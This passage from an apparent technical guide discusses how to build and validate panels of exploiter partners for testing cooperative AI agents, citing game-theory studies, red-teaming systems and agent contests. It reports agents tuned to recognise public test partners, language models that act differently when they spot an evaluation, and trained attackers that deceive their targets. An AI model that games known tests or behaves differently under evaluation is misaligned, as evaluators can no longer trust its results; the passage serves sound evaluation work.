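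But Nash averaging is a poor fit for an exploiter panel. For the tested agents' payoffs in the first table, it gives the defector a weight of 5/9, the extortioner 4/9 and each control zero, because the controls are too easy. All three agents then score exactly 1. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* itself calls the method "a harsh master" and notes that it takes control away from the user. The weights also depend on which agents are compared, so adding an agent could change the others' scores.

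*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the more general objection that ignoring copies of tasks leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. The evaluator of a deployed agent usually knows that some threats matter more than others. A simpler approach is to average the variants within each archetype, so that five wordings of a betrayer count once, and then weight the archetypes using the threat list.

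For the purchasing agent, the list gave an expected loss of $2,100 from short shipments and $1,000 from a supplier that disappears with a large payment. Suppose that agent A suffers 20 per cent of the possible loss from short shipments and 80 per cent of the loss from betrayal, while agent B suffers 60 and 10 per cent. With equal weights, B looks better, because its average loss is 35 per cent and A's is 50 per cent. Weighting by expected loss favours A, which loses $1,220 while B loses $1,360. But if losing the $50,000 payment would bankrupt the shop, its owner should choose B despite the higher expected loss. Evaluators should publish the results for each archetype along with any weighted total, so that owners can apply their own weights.

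Comparing several ranking methods is a useful way to check whether the results depend on the method. Smith and colleagues ranked the Concordia agents with Elo ratings, which estimate strength from pairwise results, and with three methods based on voting. The same three agents ranked highest each time. If the order of two agents changes with the method, the evaluator shouldn't claim that one is better.

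### Chance results and the number of matches

The largest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. Suppose ten exploiters all have a true gain of zero and each average has a standard error of 0.5, as in the earlier example with 36 matches. The largest of the ten averages then has an expected value of about 0.77. In the rock-paper-scissors study by Lanctot and colleagues, even a random player, which nobody can exploit, appeared slightly exploitable.

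The remedy is to use one set of matches to find the most successful exploiter and a fresh set to measure its gain. The average gain in the fresh matches has no upward bias for that exploiter. It may still understate the panel's true maximum, because the exploiter that did best in the first set may not be the strongest on the panel.

The number of matches depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models. For a single exploiter whose gain has standard deviation *s*, it reduces to

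*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *δ*².

Here *δ* is the smallest gain the evaluator wants to detect. The two constants set the chance of detecting it at 80 per cent and the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. With *s* = 3, the evaluator needs 71 matches to detect a gain of 1 point and 283 to detect a gain of half a point. With ten exploiters, the evaluator should set the false-alarm rate for each at 0.5 per cent to keep the overall rate below 5 per cent. Detecting a gain of 1 point then takes 120 matches for each exploiter, or 1,200 altogether.

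An evaluator can compare two agents with fewer matches by pairing the matches, so that both agents face the same partners with the same random seeds. If both agents' scores have a standard deviation of 3, detecting a difference of 1 point takes 142 unpaired matches per agent, but only 71 paired matches per agent if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller recommends pairing whenever it is practical.

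Near-duplicates can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose an agent's average score varies between wordings of the betrayer's prompt with a standard deviation of 2, and its scores in matches with the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 3. Fifty matches spread evenly over five wordings give a standard error of 0.99, but treating the matches as independent gives about half that. Playing ten times as many matches with the same five wordings lowers the correct standard error only to 0.90, while spreading the original fifty matches over 25 wordings lowers it to 0.58. Miller found that ignoring such grouping in a real reading-comprehension test made the standard error three times too small.

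Some studies have too few matches to support a separate conclusion about each pairing. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination in CoopEval three times and say that individual combinations may not give statistically significant results. They base their conclusions on totals from more than 50,000 decisions.

Detecting rare exploits takes even more matches. If a bluff works in one match out of fifty, an evaluator who runs 71 matches has a 24 per cent chance of never seeing it succeed. The usual ways of reducing noise can also hide rare exploits. Trivedi and colleagues checked their Melting Pot contest rankings with an interquartile mean, which ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This is a sensible check on a ranking, but it could remove every match in which an exploiter succeeded.

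### Resident and visitor modes

In groups, the result also depends on how many players are copies of the tested agent. Agapiou and colleagues call it resident mode when the copies are the majority of players and visitor mode when they are the minority. Leibo and colleagues use self-driving cars to explain why both modes are needed. A manufacturer doesn't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

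In resident mode, the four-player public goods game from the section on free riders might include three copies of the tested agent and one free rider. If the copies keep contributing everything, the free rider gains 6 points, so an exploiter could profitably join a group of these agents.

In visitor mode, one copy of the agent might meet three free riders. If it contributes everything, it gets 4 points, although it could have kept 10. The free riders get 14 each, which is less than the 16 they would get if everyone contributed. The coalition formula from Welfare Diplomacy therefore gives the free riders a gain of −2, even though the agent loses 6 points a round. When exploiters are in the majority, evaluators should compare the agent's payoff with its security level instead.

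Control partners are useful in both modes. A resident test with one cooperative outsider shows whether the copies will cooperate with it too. In a visitor test, the cooperative majority may already have customs, such as taking turns to clean a river. Smith and colleagues use this setting to test whether the agent recognises and follows such customs. An agent that cooperates only in its own way could do well in self-play but badly as a visitor.

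Leibo and colleagues found that agents with high self-play scores could still do poorly with unfamiliar partners. They trained some agents on the group's shared reward and others on their own. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, both kinds scored similarly in self-play for two of the learning methods. But with unfamiliar partners, the agents trained on shared reward scored closer to players that moved at random, because they had only learned to cooperate and defectors exploited them. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random players.

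The 2023 Melting Pot contest showed the opposite danger. Trivedi and colleagues ranked teams by the average return of their own agents, ignoring what the other players earned. High-scoring teams often left those players with low returns, and the problem was worst among agents that followed hand-written rules. The winning entry followed such rules, which included a way to tell its own copies from outsiders. In one recorded match, two copies of a submitted agent killed the only outsider and then shared the territory.

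The organisers concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare. Leibo and colleagues had already suggested measuring the other players' returns, though only as a secondary score. In an exploiter panel, evaluators should measure these returns separately for controls and exploiters, because good self-defence lowers an exploiter's return and should not count against the agent. Tit-for-tat, for example, cuts the defector's payoff from 5 points a round to 1.

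Evaluators can also check whether an agent treats outsiders worse because it recognises its copies. To do this, they can give all players similar names and the same message format in some runs. If the controls earn more in these runs than in runs where the agent can easily identify its copies, its cooperation depends partly on knowing who is a copy.

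## Arguing that the panel covers the threats

A panel measures how the agent behaves with the partners on it, but the agent's owner also cares about partners that nobody has built or met yet, such as next year's suppliers. To draw a conclusion about them, the evaluator needs an argument. For the purchasing agent, it rests on four claims, each of which can fail separately:

- The threat list is complete enough. This fails if suppliers can profit from a tactic that nobody wrote down.
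- Every threat on the list has a partner. This fails if the list includes colluding suppliers but every supplier on the panel acts alone.
- Every partner carries out its threat well. This fails if the bluffing supplier gives in at the first refusal.
- Passing one partner predicts passing similar ones. This fails if an agent that ignores an invented rival offer believes an invented rise in factory costs.

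Small gaps at each step can add up to a large gap in the panel's coverage. Suppose the list contains 90 per cent of the exploits the agent will meet, 90 per cent of those have a partner in the panel, 90 per cent of these partners work, and a pass carries over to similar partners 90 per cent of the time. The panel then covers only about 66 per cent of the exploits.

The evaluator can check the second claim by comparing the list with the panel, and the third with the acceptance tests described earlier. To check the first, two teams can write threat lists independently. If one team lists 20 threats, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The two lists contain 23 different threats, so about two are missing from both. The true total is probably higher, because teams that read the same papers tend to overlook the same things. The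 fourth claim is the hardest to check.

### Which partners add coverage

The number of different replies a panel's partners call for is a better measure of coverage than the number of partners, since sixty partners could tell the same lie in different words. If the same reply deals with two exploiters, the second is largely redundant.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a coverage set as any set of strategies that includes at least one best response to every possible partner. A coverage set is minimum if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. The members are best responses, not partners, so the designer still has to choose a partner for each member to be a best response to.

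In one of their games, two agents on a grid score when they arrive at the same corner at the same time. A partner can move around the grid in countless ways, but the minimum coverage set has only four members, one for each corner, so four partners are enough. The team's algorithm found all four. In another game, the agents collect three objects, and the minimum coverage set contains the six possible orders. The algorithm found five of the six in three of four runs, and four in the other. An automatic search can therefore miss replies even in a small game whose answer the researchers already know.

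*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used Rahman and colleagues' idea to choose partners for testing cooperative agents rather than training them. It trained each candidate partner together with a best response to it, then counted how often various game events occurred in the best responder's play. If *θ*ᵢ is the list of counts for candidate *i*, the similarity of two candidates is the dot product *θ*ᵢ · *θ*ⱼ. The method favours sets of candidates whose similarity matrix has a large determinant. For two candidates whose lists have length 1, the determinant is 1 − (*θ*₁ · *θ*₂)², which is 0 if their best responses are the same and 1 if the best responses have no events in common. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) used this procedure to choose 12 test partners per layout, from 24 candidates in one game and 60 in another.

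### Why the definition fits exploiters badly

In all these games, the players share one reward. The definition of a best response still works when each player has its own reward, and *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) defines it that way. Rahman and colleagues also say that minimum coverage sets aren't limited to cooperative games, although they left other games to future work. But the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that relying on the definition can lead to bad decisions about a panel of exploiters.

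The unconditional defector, the last-round defector, the random defector and the betrayer don't react to what the agent does, so the agent earns the most against each by defecting in every round. The best-response rule would therefore keep only one of them, even though go-by-majority resists the unconditional defector and loses badly to the betrayer. The always-cooperate control doesn't react to the agent either, so the best response to it is also to defect in every round, which exploits the control. The rule would count the control as a duplicate of the defectors.

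This can't happen when players share a reward, because what is best for the agent is also best for its partner. The rule also leaves out how the agent learns what kind of partner it has. The best reply to all four defectors is the same, but they mislead the agent in different ways, so the panel needs all of them.

A safer rule for removing partners is that one exploiter makes another redundant only if every plausible agent that resists the first also resists the second. Whether a partner passes this test depends on which agents the evaluator tries. Of the four reference agents in the section on defectors, only tit-for-tat resists the random defector, and it also resists the betrayer, so the betrayer looks redundant. A fifth agent, which puts its partners on probation, changes the result. It defects for the rest of the match if its partner defects in the first five rounds, and otherwise cooperates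 to the end. The random defector's average gain against this agent is −15.1, but the betrayer's is 10, so the betrayer should stay on the panel.

Best responses are more useful for finding missing partners. For example, one of the two factor-2 extortioners described earlier is fixed, while the other plays fair after 20 rounds of refusal. In a 200-round match, the agent does best against the fixed one by yielding throughout, which earns it about 450 points. Against the flexible one, it can earn about 560 by refusing for 20 rounds and then cooperating. The panel needs both extortioners because the agent should respond to them differently.

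### How much the panel found in rock-paper-scissors

The rock-paper-scissors study by Lanctot and colleagues measured how much exploitability a panel can miss. Each match lasted 1,000 throws, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, so a program's exploitability could range from 0 to 1,000. The study used 43 programs from two competitions. Twenty-five were contestants' entries, and the other 18 were simple programs, such as one that always plays rock.

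The highest winnings by any of the 43 against each program averaged 316.1. The eight learned exploiters each used one of two learning algorithms and observed the last 1, 3, 5 or 10 throws. The best of them won an average of 420.3, so the panel's share was about 75 per cent, as mentioned earlier. For most programs, the share was between 50 and 100 per cent.

There are several reasons not to expect 75 per cent elsewhere. The average includes programs that almost anything can exploit, such as the one that always plays rock. The learned exploiters may have missed better strategies, in which case the panel's true share was lower. The entries probably vary more than exploiters built by one team, because many programmers wrote them independently, each trying to beat the others. Lanctot and colleagues warn that the method works only if the population includes programs that can exploit the various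 mistakes, and a game with messages allows far more mistakes than one with three moves.

Another of their experiments bears on whether results carry over to other partners. A learner trained against all 43 programs won about 220 points a match. When it trained against 33 and then faced the other ten, it won only 120 to 130, averaged over 50 choices of the ten. The experiment measured skill at exploiting others, not resistance to exploitation, but it suggests that results with most of a population are only a rough guide to results with the rest.

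### Poker and Go programs with hidden weaknesses

A panel of strong opponents would have found almost no weaknesses in the three best poker programs in a 2016 competition. They finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, with an exploiter that knew their strategies.

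After each of its opponent's moves, this exploiter updates the probability of every hand the opponent could hold. It then chooses the move with the highest expected payoff, assuming that neither side will bet again. Slumbot and Act1 each lost more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to it, but would have lost only 750 by folding every hand. Their closest rivals had therefore exposed less than 1 per cent of this weakness. Nor could anyone tell from the matches between the programs which was safer. *DeepStack* (2017) notes that Slumbot and Act1 were practically tied, although Act1 was 1,300 thousandths less exploitable by this measure.

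Even a purpose-built exploiter can miss a weakness. With a restricted set of bets, Lisý and Bowling's exploiter lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand against another program, although the true best response would have won 90.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a trained adversary that won more than 97 per cent of its Go games against KataGo, a leading program. Amateurs beat this adversary easily, so a panel chosen by playing strength would have left it out. KataGo's developers then added positions based on the attack to its training, and the new versions defended well against that adversary. But resisting the old attack did not guarantee resistance to a new one. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a newly trained adversary beat one of these versions in 91 per cent of games by getting it to give away two stones again and again. The new attack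 worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead.

### Fixed partners and learned exploiters in the same study

Piche and colleagues tested the same language-model agents against both fixed partners and exploiters trained against those agents. They used three games of ten rounds each. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they renamed the moves A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise the game. In Split No-Comm, players divide items without talking, and in Trust-and-Split they also exchange messages. Models from several families became greedy in all three games when they trained against copies of themselves for their own reward.

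Advantage Alignment, which teaches an agent to help its partner only while the agent is doing well, changes how much credit training gives to each move. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average result in comparable games. Write *A*ₜ for the agent's advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ for its partner's. The agent's move then gets the credit

*A*ₜ + *βγBₜ* × (sum over earlier rounds *k* of *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*ₖ).

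Here *β* sets the strength of the added term, and *γ* gives recent rounds more weight. For example, suppose both are 1 and a helpful move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 3, the credit is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so training makes the agent more likely to help. If they add up to −3, the credit is −7, and training makes the agent less likely to help.

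The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way eight times for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperates. Against a partner that always defects, they lost the first round and then mostly defected, much like tit-for-tat. The table shows average points per round in the other two games, with the agent's score first.

| Partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
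|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Two defectors earn 82.5 each in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, so the agents lost very little by first trying to cooperate with a defector. But the agents took advantage of cooperators, which a panel without control partners would not have shown. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator earned 37.1 with them, compared with 49.9 with a copy of itself.

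The fixed partners could not show how the agents would fare against an opponent that had learned to exploit them, so the team trained new Qwen models against frozen opponents in Trust-and-Split. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to misstate which hand wins. In the transcripts, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't consider whether its partner was deceiving it. A similar exploiter began to profit from GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps, though the team could afford only one run. The models trained against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned them more than trying to exploit the agents.

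This is much stronger evidence of robustness than a pass against a fixed defector. But it comes from one training method and an attacker no larger than its target, and a stronger attacker might have found a trick that did not turn up in these runs. Piche and colleagues say their evidence is empirical and gives no worst-case guarantee.

The averages also combine very different agents. In Split No-Comm, two of the eight training runs stayed at the payoff for constant defection, and a third drifted slightly below the best score. If the first two earned 82.5 each, the other six averaged about 119, well above the reported 109.8. In Trust-and-Split, two runs became greedy, and in the prisoner's dilemma one was unstable. In the failed runs, the probabilities used to generate text had drifted from those used in training, which led to bad updates and wrongly formatted answers. An argument for coverage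 therefore has to be about the particular frozen copy that someone will deploy.

### Three tests for gaps

An evaluator can train an exploiter against the tested agent and compare its gain with the largest gain on the panel. If the panel's best exploiter gains 2 points and the learned one gains 10, the panel has missed something important. The transcripts should show what the learned exploiter did, and the evaluator can add that exploit to later panels. If the learned exploiter gains no more than the panel's best, the result is reassuring only if the training method works, so the evaluator should first test the method on an agent with a known weakness. Because training is unstable, the evaluator also needs several runs. Each run against GPT-OSS-120B took Piche and colleagues about 56 hours on one H100 graphics processor, so this test is practical for an important agent but perhaps not for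 every minor update.

Another test is to remove one archetype and see whether results against the others predict how agents do against it. For example, the unconditional defector gains −16 against both tit-for-tat and go-by-majority, so a prediction based on it alone must be the same for both agents. But the betrayer gains −6 against tit-for-tat and 10 against go-by-majority, so any such prediction is wrong by at least 8 points for one of them. Results from Liu and colleagues show the same problem in negotiation. Their trained buyer's reward of 0.77 with an ordinary seller was close to its 0.70 with the begging seller, but far from its 0.12 with the unyielding one.

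If agents' scores against the other archetypes poorly predict their scores against the one left out, the panel could also miss a serious weakness to an archetype that nobody thought of. Good predictions are encouraging, but they don't prove that scores against an unlisted archetype would be equally predictable. The test needs results from many different agents, because almost any formula will seem to fit only four or five. The evaluator should predict each agent's score with a formula fitted to the other agents, and check that these predictions are more accurate than guessing the average.

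Predictions are especially risky if developers have used the panel to improve their agents. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs for a capture-the-flag game between teams of boats. Programs from one method won 78 per cent of games against the five opponents used to select them, but only 34 per cent against five others. The difficulty of the new opponents doesn't fully explain this drop, because programs from a method that kept adding its own best programs as opponents won about 74 per cent against the original five and 62 per cent against the new ones.

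The remaining test is to sample many partners from a generator, a program that produces exploiters at random. Suppose the evaluator draws 60 and none exploits the agent. If a share *p* of the generator's possible exploiters would succeed, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 4.9 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is about 5 per cent. If one of the 60 succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 7.7 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 299 partners with no successes.

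The calculation assumes that the 60 draws are independent and that the test detects every successful exploiter. If the generator writes only six plans and rewords each one ten times, the evaluator may have only six independent draws, which would raise the bound to 39 per cent. If the test uses so few matches that it misses one successful exploiter in five, the bound for 60 independent draws rises from 4.9 to 6.1 per cent.

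More importantly, the bound applies only to that generator. ZSC-Eval, for example, generates partners by rewarding them for randomly chosen events, such as completing a particular task, but it also gives every partner the game's shared reward to prevent sabotage. An agent could pass against thousands of these partners without meeting an exploiter. An evaluator adapting the method would have to replace the shared reward with the partner's own profit. Even then, real attackers don't choose tactics at random, since they can copy whichever one works.

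### Searching for attackers and harmful behaviour

A weak attacker can make an agent look safe. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market in which 18 self-interested agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods. If both sides of a trade chose to use a mediator, neither could cheat. During the run, 16 attackers joined in stages. When the attackers were scripted defectors, the honest agents earned a total of 1,556 points on the study's measure. Ng and Shen then replaced the scripts with language models and revised the models' instructions over six versions, learning from each version's failures.

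The honest agents earned 1,773 with the first version of the language-model attackers, more than with the scripted defectors, because the attackers served as extra trading partners. They earned 1,350 with the sixth version, 13.3 per cent less than with the scripted defectors. The attackers in the sixth version mentioned real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also made tempting offers they did not intend to honour. Each version ran only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But an evaluator who stopped after the first version would have concluded that language-model attackers were harmless.

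The sixth version also points to a gap in the purchasing agent's threat list, where no row includes a supplier that turns the agent against an honest competitor. The misreporting lever could cover this tactic if it includes lies about other people, but a partner that lies only about its own costs wouldn't test for it.

Other systems automate more of the search. *Profit is the Red Team* improves its opponents by automatically rewriting their instructions. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) also automates the design of the games. Its system divides a behaviour such as betrayal into up to 15 more specific behaviours. It then picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 or invents new ones, and changes the rules, the opponents or the player's instructions to make the behaviour more tempting. A coding agent builds the changed game and writes checks to detect the behaviour.

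Five models played the resulting 204 scenarios three times each. They attempted the target behaviour in 45.2 per cent of episodes, averaged over six behaviours. The rate was 49.7 per cent for betrayal, 54.8 per cent for deception and 13.3 per cent for covert coordination. Much of this behaviour might have occurred without the changes. In the 60 scenarios with a matching control, the changes raised the attempt rate by an average of only 10.9 percentage points, and they made no difference for covert coordination.

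Fig measures whether the tested model betrays or deceives others, whereas an exploiter panel measures whether others can exploit it. Evaluators can still use Fig's search to find situations in which ordinary models become exploiters, and then put the tested agent in the victim's role. The invented games added 24 kinds of situation to the 154 from a catalogue of 135 existing games, and 15 of the new kinds produced the target behaviour. The catalogue had therefore left out useful tests, and a threat list written by hand probably does too. Using the system costs about $210 per behaviour, not counting the matches. Its output also needs human review, because some apparent betrayal and cooperation came from models misreading the rules.

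Gu and colleagues also tried to predict from a game's description whether a model would attempt a behaviour, using 16 games left out of the fitting. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always guessing a behaviour's usual frequency scored 0.214. The best predictor, a language model that had seen 16 examples, scored 0.197, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.150 to 0.246, so it may be no better than that guess. For exploitation of loopholes, it scored 0.249, worse than the guess's 0.174. If the purchasing agent moves to a marketplace with different rules, its owner should therefore run the panel again under those rules, even if the suppliers stay the same.

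## Keeping part of the panel hidden from developers

To argue that a panel covers the threats, evaluators must assume that the agent treats unfamiliar partners much as it treats those on the panel. Developers can make this assumption false, on purpose or by accident, by fitting the agent to partners they know. To detect this, evaluators can add a held-out panel of partners that developers can't inspect or train against before the final test.

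### How an agent comes to fit known partners

The crudest way to pass a public panel is to hard-code recognition of its partners. If every betrayer opens with the same greeting, one line of code can make the agent defect in the round when the betrayer first defects. The agent then passes the test without getting any better at noticing betrayal.

The winners of the 2023 Melting Pot contest used rules like this to recognise their own agents. Trivedi and colleagues describe the rules for Territory: Rooms, a game in which nine players claim walls. Each copy of the agent began by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed order, so a neighbour that did anything else had to be an outsider. Copies that met later also greeted each other with the beam. Since each copy had only eight other players to greet, any player that fired the beam more than eight times had to be an outsider.

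Developers can also exploit what they know about a partner's rules. Some of the contest's public partners cooperated until they had been defected against a set number of times, from one to three, and then defected for good. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent tuned for a partner that tolerates one defection can defect once early and again in the last round, earning 34 points instead of 30. One of the top six teams wrote that partners of this kind gave it a reason to defect. This kind of tuning makes an agent exploit the cooperative partners that serve as the panel's controls.

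Training can have the same effect even when no one writes a rule. For example, Li and colleagues' capture-the-flag programs did much worse against opponents that were not used to select them.

A language model may tailor its play to a partner without help from its developers, because its training data describes the famous strategies. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports seven tournaments from 2025 in which models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly against ten classic strategies. The models wrote a reason before each move. Two other language models classified about 3,200 of these reasons, and the stricter one found a hypothesis about the opponent in 73 per cent of them.

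Some of the hypotheses were correct. One Gemini model noticed that its opponent alternated between cooperation and defection, and predicted the next move. Another Gemini model justified cooperating by describing tit-for-tat as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, and citing its success in such games. That match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, so defection would have earned more even against tit-for-tat. The model also miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33.

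Nobody scored the guesses for accuracy, and at least one was wrong. After six rounds of mutual cooperation, a Gemini model concluded that its opponent was playing either always cooperate or tit-for-tat. The opponent was playing win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. All three strategies would have cooperated in those six rounds.

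The paper argues that the models were reasoning rather than reciting what they had memorised. One sign is that the newer Gemini model cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds when matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, but in only 2 per cent when the chance was 75 per cent. Working out a partner's pattern from its moves is useful in deployment. Recall is a problem for evaluators because it helps only with partners that appear in the literature.

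A partner that changes strategy partway through a match is harder to counter with a memorized response. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* tested models and people against such a partner. According to its results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt and ten human participants took 5.4, although its introduction describes the models as slower than people. The prompt told the models that they were playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma, so they could draw on any training data about the game.

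### When the agent recognises the test

Even when developers don't know about a partner, the agent can still recognise it as part of a test. In an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli cites five papers from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. She thinks the risk is greatest in simulations that look nothing like the settings where agents now work. Most games in this field fit that description.

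An agent that recognizes the test could distort the results in either direction. It may expect a trick and resist a bluffer that would fool it in deployment. It may also expect someone to read the transcript, and so treat a control partner more generously than it would treat a real supplier.

The evaluator can check for this by disguising the game without changing its incentives. Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by three and adding two turns the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 17, 11, 5 and 2, but in a match of fixed length the best response to every strategy stays the same. The evaluator can also rename the moves, as Piche and colleagues did. If the agent then cooperates much more or less with the same partner, it was responding partly to how the game looked. For the purchasing agent, a better disguise would be a simulated marketplace with realistic order forms and messages. Tilli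 suggests that tests of one property at a time may be easier to disguise than simulations of a whole cooperation problem.

### Three levels of hiding

A held-out partner can differ from the public ones in three ways:

- New settings: the partner has the same code or prompt as a public one, but different numbers. For example, a betrayer might turn after three rounds instead of five.
- New implementation: developers know the archetype, but someone has built this partner afresh, with different wording, different code or another language model.
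- Undisclosed archetype: developers don't know that the panel contains this kind of exploiter.

Suppose the developers know of only one exploiter, a betrayer that always opens with the same greeting and starts defecting after five rounds. Their agent normally follows go-by-majority, which cooperates with partners that have mostly cooperated. But if the agent sees the greeting, it defects from round six onwards. The table gives the ten-round totals for the agent and for tit-for-tat against this partner.

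| Partner | Tuned agent | Tit-for-tat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public betrayer | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| New settings: turns after three rounds | 14 | 15 | −1 |
| New implementation: turns after five rounds, no greeting | 15 | 19 | −4 |
| Undisclosed archetype: defects in every second round | 15 | 23 | −8 |

The agent's own score falls most with the new settings, by 6 points, compared with 5 in each of the other two cases. Part of that drop occurs because a betrayer that turns earlier is harder for everyone, and tit-for-tat also earns 4 points less against it. Relative to tit-for-tat, the agent loses 2 points with the new settings, 5 with the new implementation and 9 with the undisclosed archetype. Evaluators should therefore run a reference agent against every hidden partner and measure the tested agent's drop relative to it.

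A relative drop in performance with new settings suggests that the agent has memorised specific numbers, such as the round in which a partner turns exploitative. An agent that expects this in round six will keep cooperating through rounds four and five with a partner that has already turned. Its developers could correct this by training it with partners that turn in different rounds.

A drop with a new implementation suggests that the agent relied on something superficial. Without the greeting, this agent is go-by-majority, which keeps cooperating with the betrayer to the end. Evaluators should keep the settings the same when they test for this, because if the new betrayer also started defecting in a different round, they couldn't tell which change caused the drop.

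A drop with an undisclosed archetype shows that the agent's defences don't extend to that tactic. It isn't evidence of tuning, because developers who had never seen the panel could have built an agent with the same weakness. In the example, the partner keeps its share of cooperative moves at or above one half, so go-by-majority never retaliates. This test is the closest of the three to deployment, where partners may use tactics that nobody has listed. But a good result against one undisclosed archetype is weak evidence of how the agent will do against another.

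Evaluators also have to hide some control partners. Otherwise, developers could build an agent that cooperates only with the public controls and defects against everyone else. No hidden exploiter in the ten-round game could gain from that agent, so only a hidden control would reveal that it defects against honest partners it doesn't recognize.

### The Melting Pot contest

The 2023 contest hid most of its partners and still rewarded tuning. Teams submitted agents for four games, and the organisers tested them in scenarios, each of which combined a game with a particular group of partners. The contest had three phases:

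| Phase | Scenarios | What teams could see or change | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Could see the partners' code and descriptions | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | Received scores for ten days and could adjust their agents | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden | Could only choose up to three earlier submissions | 23 | 8 |

The final 51 scenarios included the 12 practice scenarios, three for each game. Teams had therefore already received scores on nearly a quarter of the final test and could have adjusted their agents to those scenarios. The average over the other 39 would have been a cleaner measure.

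Eight teams beat the best baseline in every phase, so this count is no evidence that agents did worse with hidden partners. Yet Trivedi and colleagues concluded that teams had overfitted their agents, fitting them too closely to the contest. The top two teams ranked so high because they did well in a few of the games, and they did badly in others.

One likely reason is that the organisers hid too little. The hidden scenarios came from the same distribution as the public ones and differed in features such as the number of partners or the mix of reciprocating and convention-following partners, so they mainly tested new settings, in the sense used above. The organisers suspected that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had intended.

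In Clean Up, a game about harvesting apples and cleaning a river, five of the nine public scenarios included partners that reciprocate, and this was in their descriptions. In one recorded game, the partners would start cleaning once a tested agent did. Copies of one submitted agent lined up to identify each other, started cleaning so that the partners would too, and then went back to eating apples. This trick can work on a reciprocating partner the agent has never met.

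The contest also hid the partners, but teams knew that their rank depended on the average return of their own agents. They could therefore improve their rank by mastering a few games or by ignoring what happened to others. The organisers thought that ranking teams on each game separately would have stopped them from winning by doing well in only a few games.

Hidden partners also didn't stop the winning entry from recognising its own copies. Its developers had written separate rules for each game and refined them by watching how they performed. The opening routine with the claiming beam would identify any partner as an outsider unless that partner happened to perform it too. The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning wouldn't exploit the difference between copies and outsiders, and they hadn't allowed for hand-written agents.

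An evaluator who finds a signal that the agent uses to recognize copies of itself can build hidden partners that imitate it. Adding the signal to a control partner shows how much better the agent treats players it takes for copies, and adding it to an exploiter shows whether other players can use the signal to take advantage of the agent.

### The Concordia contest

The successor contest in 2024 used language-model agents and changed more between development and the final test. The organisers announced in the call for entries, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, that agents would meet both familiar and unfamiliar partners. During development, participants could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. They made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams submitted final entries.

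The final test had 14 hidden scenarios. Smith and colleagues changed the time, place and number of players, and used partners that participants hadn't seen. All the partners in the development phase were inclined to cooperate, but some groups of partners in the final were not, so the organisers could check whether agents adapted when there was no opportunity to cooperate. These uncooperative partners were close to an undisclosed archetype, although the organisers had told participants to build agents that avoid irrational losses.

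The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in development, and Smith and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain the gap.

It is unknown how much of the drop was due to overfitting, because the partners, settings and degree of hostility all changed at once. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which disrupted comparisons with earlier scores. The overall figure of 0.426 does not measure the drop either, because it depends heavily on how hard the chosen scenarios were. Agents averaged almost 0.9 in one scenario and much less in others.

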